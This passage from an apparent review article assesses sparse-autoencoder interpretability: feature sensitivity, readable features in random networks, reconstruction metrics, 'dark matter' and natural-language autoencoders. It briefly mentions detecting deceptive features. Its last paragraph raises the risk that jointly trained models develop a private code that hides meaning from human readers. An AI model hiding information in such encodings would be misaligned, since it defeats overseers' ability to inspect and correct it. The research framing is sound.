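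Of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 94% fired on more than half of the new texts. The other 82 fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. These failures seem genuine. People compared 62 of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, and rated 79% of them "indistinguishable", almost the same as the 83% for real examples.

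These results look much better than Anthropic's, but Tian and colleagues required a feature to respond only to text very similar to its own examples, whereas Anthropic required it to respond to everything under a broad heading such as "brain sciences". The results likely differ because many features reliably detect something narrower than their names suggest.

The 6% also comes from a favourable sample. Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of 10,000 random features. They dropped features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples and those that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. They acknowledge that this may favour simpler features. They also found that average sensitivity falls as autoencoders get larger, which is a problem for anyone hoping to find rarer concepts by adding more features.

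In August 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a similar gap, in which a "flower" feature might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another. They built a test for this problem in which Claude reads two nearly identical sentences and predicts which one activates the feature. One version of the test gives more weight to strong activations. They warned that their tests measure only one notion of interpretability.

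The position paper *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, from ICML 2026, lists several such notions. A unit might fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect a concept, have a short description, play a single causal role, or resist being split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, the inputs that strongly activate the showcased brain sciences feature are coherent, but the feature misses much of the topic.

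### Readable features in random networks

An autoencoder might find readable features even in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on versions with random weights, then scored 100 random features from each autoencoder. To score a feature, they gave a language model an explanation of it and a piece of text with highlighted tokens, and had the model predict whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

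In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was smaller for larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the researchers gave each word a new random input every time it appeared.

That control suggests how a random network can produce readable features. Normally, a given token enters the network as the same list of numbers each time. Random weights scramble the list consistently, so an autoencoder can still learn a feature for a particular token. The explanation "this feature fires on the word *file*" is also very easy to test.

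Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the autoencoder's features fired on single tokens, such as "span" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and they couldn't find sensible explanations for these. They concluded that training gives the model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

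When the Pythia results came out, several researchers defended autoencoders. They accepted the results but blamed the scoring method, which gives high scores to single-token features. They expected features from real models to be much better on inspection. One pointed to a feature that tracks a token's position as something a random model wouldn't produce.

Heap and colleagues' own data support much of this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, while in random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The researchers argue that a high average interpretability score isn't evidence of learned computation, not that autoencoders learn nothing from training, and the replies don't rebut that argument.

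This makes some of the earlier evidence weaker than it looks. Claude's success at predicting when features fire could partly reflect simple features that any network would have. The 74% score on output tokens is harder to explain this way. The autoencoder learns only from a layer's activations, not from what the rest of the model does with them. If a feature for Arabic script also makes Arabic characters more likely, that link must come from the trained model.

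### Sampling text instead of features

Even if most features are readable, the ones that matter for a particular answer may not be. Measuring how often features explain what a model does requires a random sample of prompts, including those on which the explanation fails. For the 2023 model, Bricken and colleagues published a display of every feature active on each token of 25 texts. It shows which features appear together on a token, including any that make no sense. Scoring all the active features on randomly chosen text would also count dense features in proportion to how often they are active, whereas a random sample of features counts each one equally.

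## How much of the model do the features leave out? Reconstruction loss and dark matter

Even someone who could interpret every active feature would see only what the autoencoder reconstructed. How much this leaves out was the question Bricken and colleagues were "least able to answer".

### Variance explained and loss recovered

The simplest measure compares the rebuilt activations with the true ones:

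$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}$$

Both sums run over a large sample of tokens, and **x̄** is the average activation. The score ranges from 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the average to 1 for a perfect one. Templeton and colleagues report that all three of their Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders scored at least 65%, so the features missed up to 35% of the variance.

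A high score doesn't rule out a missing concept. In the invented example from the first section, the activation (4, 2, 1) has a squared length of 21, and the squared error is 1. If the average activation were zero, the features would explain 20/21 of this activation, or about 95%, even though none of them represents the fifth concept.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. A researcher who posts as StefanHex has warned that people compute "explained variance" in different ways. The formula above sums over all tokens before dividing, but some software computes a score for each token and then averages the scores. Suppose two tokens each have a squared error of 1, and their squared distances from the average activation are 100 and 2. The first method gives 1 − 2/102, or 98%. The second averages 99% and 50%, which gives about 75%.

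Loss recovered measures how much the errors harm the model's predictions. The loss here is the language model's own, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct next token. Researchers run the model normally, then with the rebuilt activations, then with the activations set to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

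The main 2023 autoencoder recovered 79% of the loss, so using its rebuilt activations raised the model's loss 21% as much as zeroing the layer did. The largest autoencoder in the same series, with 131,072 features and the same sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5%.

Bricken and colleagues advise taking both figures with "a significant grain of salt". They expect a long tail of rare features, so each extra percentage point would take more features than the last. They also doubt all the features behind the 79% are cleanly interpretable. But they think the figure measures something real, because individual features, such as the one for Arabic script, affect the model's predictions in the expected way.

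Zeroing activations can do so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put an autoencoder into GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and the loss rose from 2.88 to 3.06. Zeroing the same activations raised it above 10. If we take the zeroed loss as exactly 10, the autoencoder recovered (10 − 3.06) / (10 − 2.88) = 6.94 / 7.12, or 97.5% of the loss. They didn't consider it a particularly good autoencoder, and most of its features were dead.

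A loss above 10 is close to the 10.8 that GPT-2 XL would get by guessing at random among the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The autoencoder was in the residual stream, which carries everything the earlier layers have computed, so zeroing that stream destroys nearly all the information the model has about the text. Against a baseline with a loss of 4, the same reconstruction would have recovered only 84%. Bricken and colleagues zeroed only the neurons of a single layer and left the rest of the model running, so their 79% can't be compared directly with the 97.5% and isn't evidence that their autoencoder was worse.

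### Converting the lost performance into compute

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed a more informative scale, based on how much training compute an ordinary language model would need to perform as well as the original model does with rebuilt activations. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure, but with the rebuilt activations, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

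These two figures describe the same autoencoder. They look so different because a language model learns grammar and common phrases early in training, which accounts for most of the fall in its loss. Later improvements barely change the loss but take an enormous amount of compute. The 10% measures damage to the model's performance, and doesn't mean that anyone understands a tenth of GPT-4.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had argued for the same scale in a December 2023 dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. He complained that interpretability explained too little of what models do. GPT-2 small is most of the way from a crude baseline to GPT-4, so an explanation can score very well without covering anything that makes GPT-4 clever. A rough estimate in the dialogue was that explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over predictions from word or word-pair frequencies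 would leave performance at the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation of 90% might then cover only abilities that pose no safety concern. Greenblatt thought that large models needed about 99%.

A defender of the field replied that some of the lost performance might come from the test. Swapping in approximate activations puts the model into states that don't occur in normal use, and later layers may handle these badly even if the explanation is mostly right. This is a fair objection to blaming all of the lost performance on gaps in our understanding, but it doesn't establish how much of the loss comes from the test.

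How much the missing performance matters also depends on the goal. Understanding the gist of one behaviour may need far less than 99%. But the defender agreed that listing every feature to rule out a deceptive one would need something like 99.9%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes his team's later move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards work it can test on practical tasks.

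### Missing features

Templeton and colleagues looked for missing features by giving Sonnet a prompt naming a concept and taking the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. For Richard Feynman, an explanation about mid-20th-century physicists in general would fail, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

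This test found features for about 60% of London's boroughs, even though Sonnet could name dozens of streets in many of them. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the search would miss a feature that ranked below fifth or fired only on an earlier token.

Whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often the concept appeared in the training text. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. An autoencoder was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest autoencoder, with about 12 million live features, that is a little less than one appearance in 12 million tokens.

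A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore require about a billion live features. The training data would probably have to grow in proportion, because the autoencoder needs enough examples of a concept to learn it. Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They estimate that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet did.

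Chris Olah calls these rare missing features "dark matter". In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, he says the team had found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops there and where streets intersect. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, there should be at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Olah compares the autoencoder to an early telescope that shows only the brightest stars. He thinks most features may be too rare to find without a much more efficient method, although rare features also matter less because the model seldom uses them.

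This estimate assumes roughly one feature per place. A model could instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for coffee, the neighbourhood and the words in the shop's name. The borough test therefore shows that the list of features is incomplete, but not how much information is missing. Even if a combination of features captures a rare and dangerous concept, someone searching the list for that concept would not find it, because no label would mention it.

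### What the reconstruction error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call reconstruction error "dark matter" in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They started from a puzzling result by Gao and colleagues, in which the error seemed to level off above zero as autoencoders grew. If the error came only from missing features, it should keep shrinking as larger autoencoders learned more of them.

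They studied public autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

They first predicted the size of each error, measured as its squared length, from a weighted sum of the numbers in the original activation. The predictions had an R² of 70% to 95%, so they accounted for that share of the variation in size. The researchers then used a matrix to predict the error itself from the activation. This was harder, with an R² of 15% to 72%. They call the predicted part of the error "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error".

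The earlier example shows how a missing feature can cause linear error. When only features A and B fire, the error is the part of the activation along the direction of the missing feature E. For an activation (x₁, x₂, x₃), this is (0.8x₂ − 0.6x₃) × (0, 0.8, −0.6), which a matrix can calculate exactly. For (4, 2, 1), it gives (0, 0.8, −0.6), the same error as before. Shrinkage, in which features fire too weakly, also causes linear error. But error from shrinkage alone would point in almost the same direction as the activation, and the predicted error matched that direction only loosely.

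Engels and colleagues then compared autoencoders of different sizes that had about the same number of features active per token. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, larger autoencoders had less error overall but about as much nonlinear error. In an invented example, switching to a larger autoencoder might reduce the unexplained variance from 30% to 25% because the linear part falls from 15% to 10%, while the nonlinear part stays at 15%.

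If this pattern continues, making autoencoders larger will never remove the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues suspect that this error contains few unlearned features. To test this, they trained one new autoencoder on the nonlinear error and another on the linear error. The first left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the second, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. A more powerful method of choosing which features fire, and how strongly, reduced the total error slightly but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

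These differences fit the hypothesis, but five points is a small gap. The first new autoencoder still explained 41% of the nonlinear error, so that error has some structure that features can capture. The evidence that nonlinear error stays constant as autoencoders grow comes mainly from one layer in each of two fairly small models. In the other layers tested, it fell somewhat with autoencoder size. It also fell when more features could fire at once.

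However, when the researchers added either part of the error back to the rebuilt activations, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. A study that ignores the nonlinear error therefore leaves out something the model uses.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) includes the reconstruction error in its graphs, which show how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. Each error node stands for whatever the features failed to reconstruct at a given layer and token. Arrows lead out of these nodes but not into them, so a reader can see how much the unexplained part contributed to an answer, but not what it represents or what caused it. This is much better than leaving the error out, but a graph dominated by error nodes explains very little.

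### Why low error is not enough

An autoencoder can have a low error without explaining anything. The easiest way to lower the error is to let more features fire, but at the limit this defeats the purpose of the method, because the original neurons already reproduce the activation perfectly. Gao and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, an autoencoder with unlimited features that uses only one at a time. It could avoid all error by acting as a giant lookup table, with a separate feature for every possible activation.

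Every measure described so far also includes features that researchers can't interpret. Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of the firings they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear meaning. Their 98.2% figure gives these firings the same weight as any others.

Readable features can mislead too. In a comment on the 2023 dialogue, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq imagined a model that draws animals. Its early layers turn the request into 50 numbers for traits such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers use those numbers to draw the animal. An autoencoder trained on the later layers might learn features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because describing the data by animal is sparse. The features would be readable and the reconstruction error could be low, even though the later layers don't use the concept of a giraffe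 to draw one.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought this was less likely in a language model, which does thousands of different tasks but only a few at a time. An autoencoder with a limited number of features might therefore do better to learn the 50 shared numbers than a separate feature for every animal. Even so, we can't tell from reconstruction error alone which kind of feature the autoencoder has learned.

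### Rebuilding activations from the explanations

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues suggested a stricter test. Researchers would give a language model only the written explanation of each feature and have it predict how strongly the feature fires on each token. They would then use the decoder to turn these predictions into activations and measure how well the original model performed with them. Features that nobody could explain would add errors, and those that fire often would hurt performance more than those that fire rarely.

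They didn't run the test because of the cost. With 100,000 features, one text of 4,096 tokens would require about 410 million predictions, which they estimated would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. At the same rate, their main autoencoder, with 4,096 features, would have cost about $500 to $1,000 per text, and a proper test would need many texts.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tried, on GPT-2 small, a version that needs little compute. They replaced English explanations with short patterns of tokens and wildcards, which a simple program can match against a text. For each feature, the program took passages on which the feature fired, found the shortest ending that still made it fire, and checked which tokens in that ending could be replaced with wildcards. GPT-2 small ran better on activations rebuilt from these patterns than on a baseline that captured only pairs of adjacent tokens,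 and results improved with larger and sparser autoencoders. But that baseline is easy to beat, and these patterns can't express an idea such as deception.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran the test with English explanations. They replaced one layer of a model with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to imitate what a layer does. A language model then predicted the activity of the transcoder's features from their explanations. The result was about as bad as setting the layer's output to zero. They got similar results with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream.

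This failure is striking because explanations often do well when researchers score one feature at a time. Part of the reason may be that so few features are active at once. Suppose 50 of 10,000 features should be firing, and the predictor wrongly switches on just 1% of the others. That adds about 100 false firings, twice as many as the real ones, so an explanation accurate enough to recognise a feature can still be far too vague to replace it.

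A newer Anthropic method describes activations in English instead of using a fixed list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to write the description and another to rebuild the activation from it. They first train both on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be processing as it reads a passage. According to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the descriptions account for about 30% to 40% of the variance after this stage. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to reward accurate reconstruction. AI Beat (2026) gives a final figure of 60% to 80% for Claude Haiku and Opus models.

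That is in the same range as the "at least 65%" for Sonnet's sparse autoencoders, but the models differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods. The result is impressive because all the information has to pass through text. Still, a person may not understand everything the text conveys. The two models train together, so they could come to use particular words or phrasings as a private code. The training includes a penalty meant to prevent this, but accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the description means what it appears to mean, or show whether the missing 20% to 40% contains something important.
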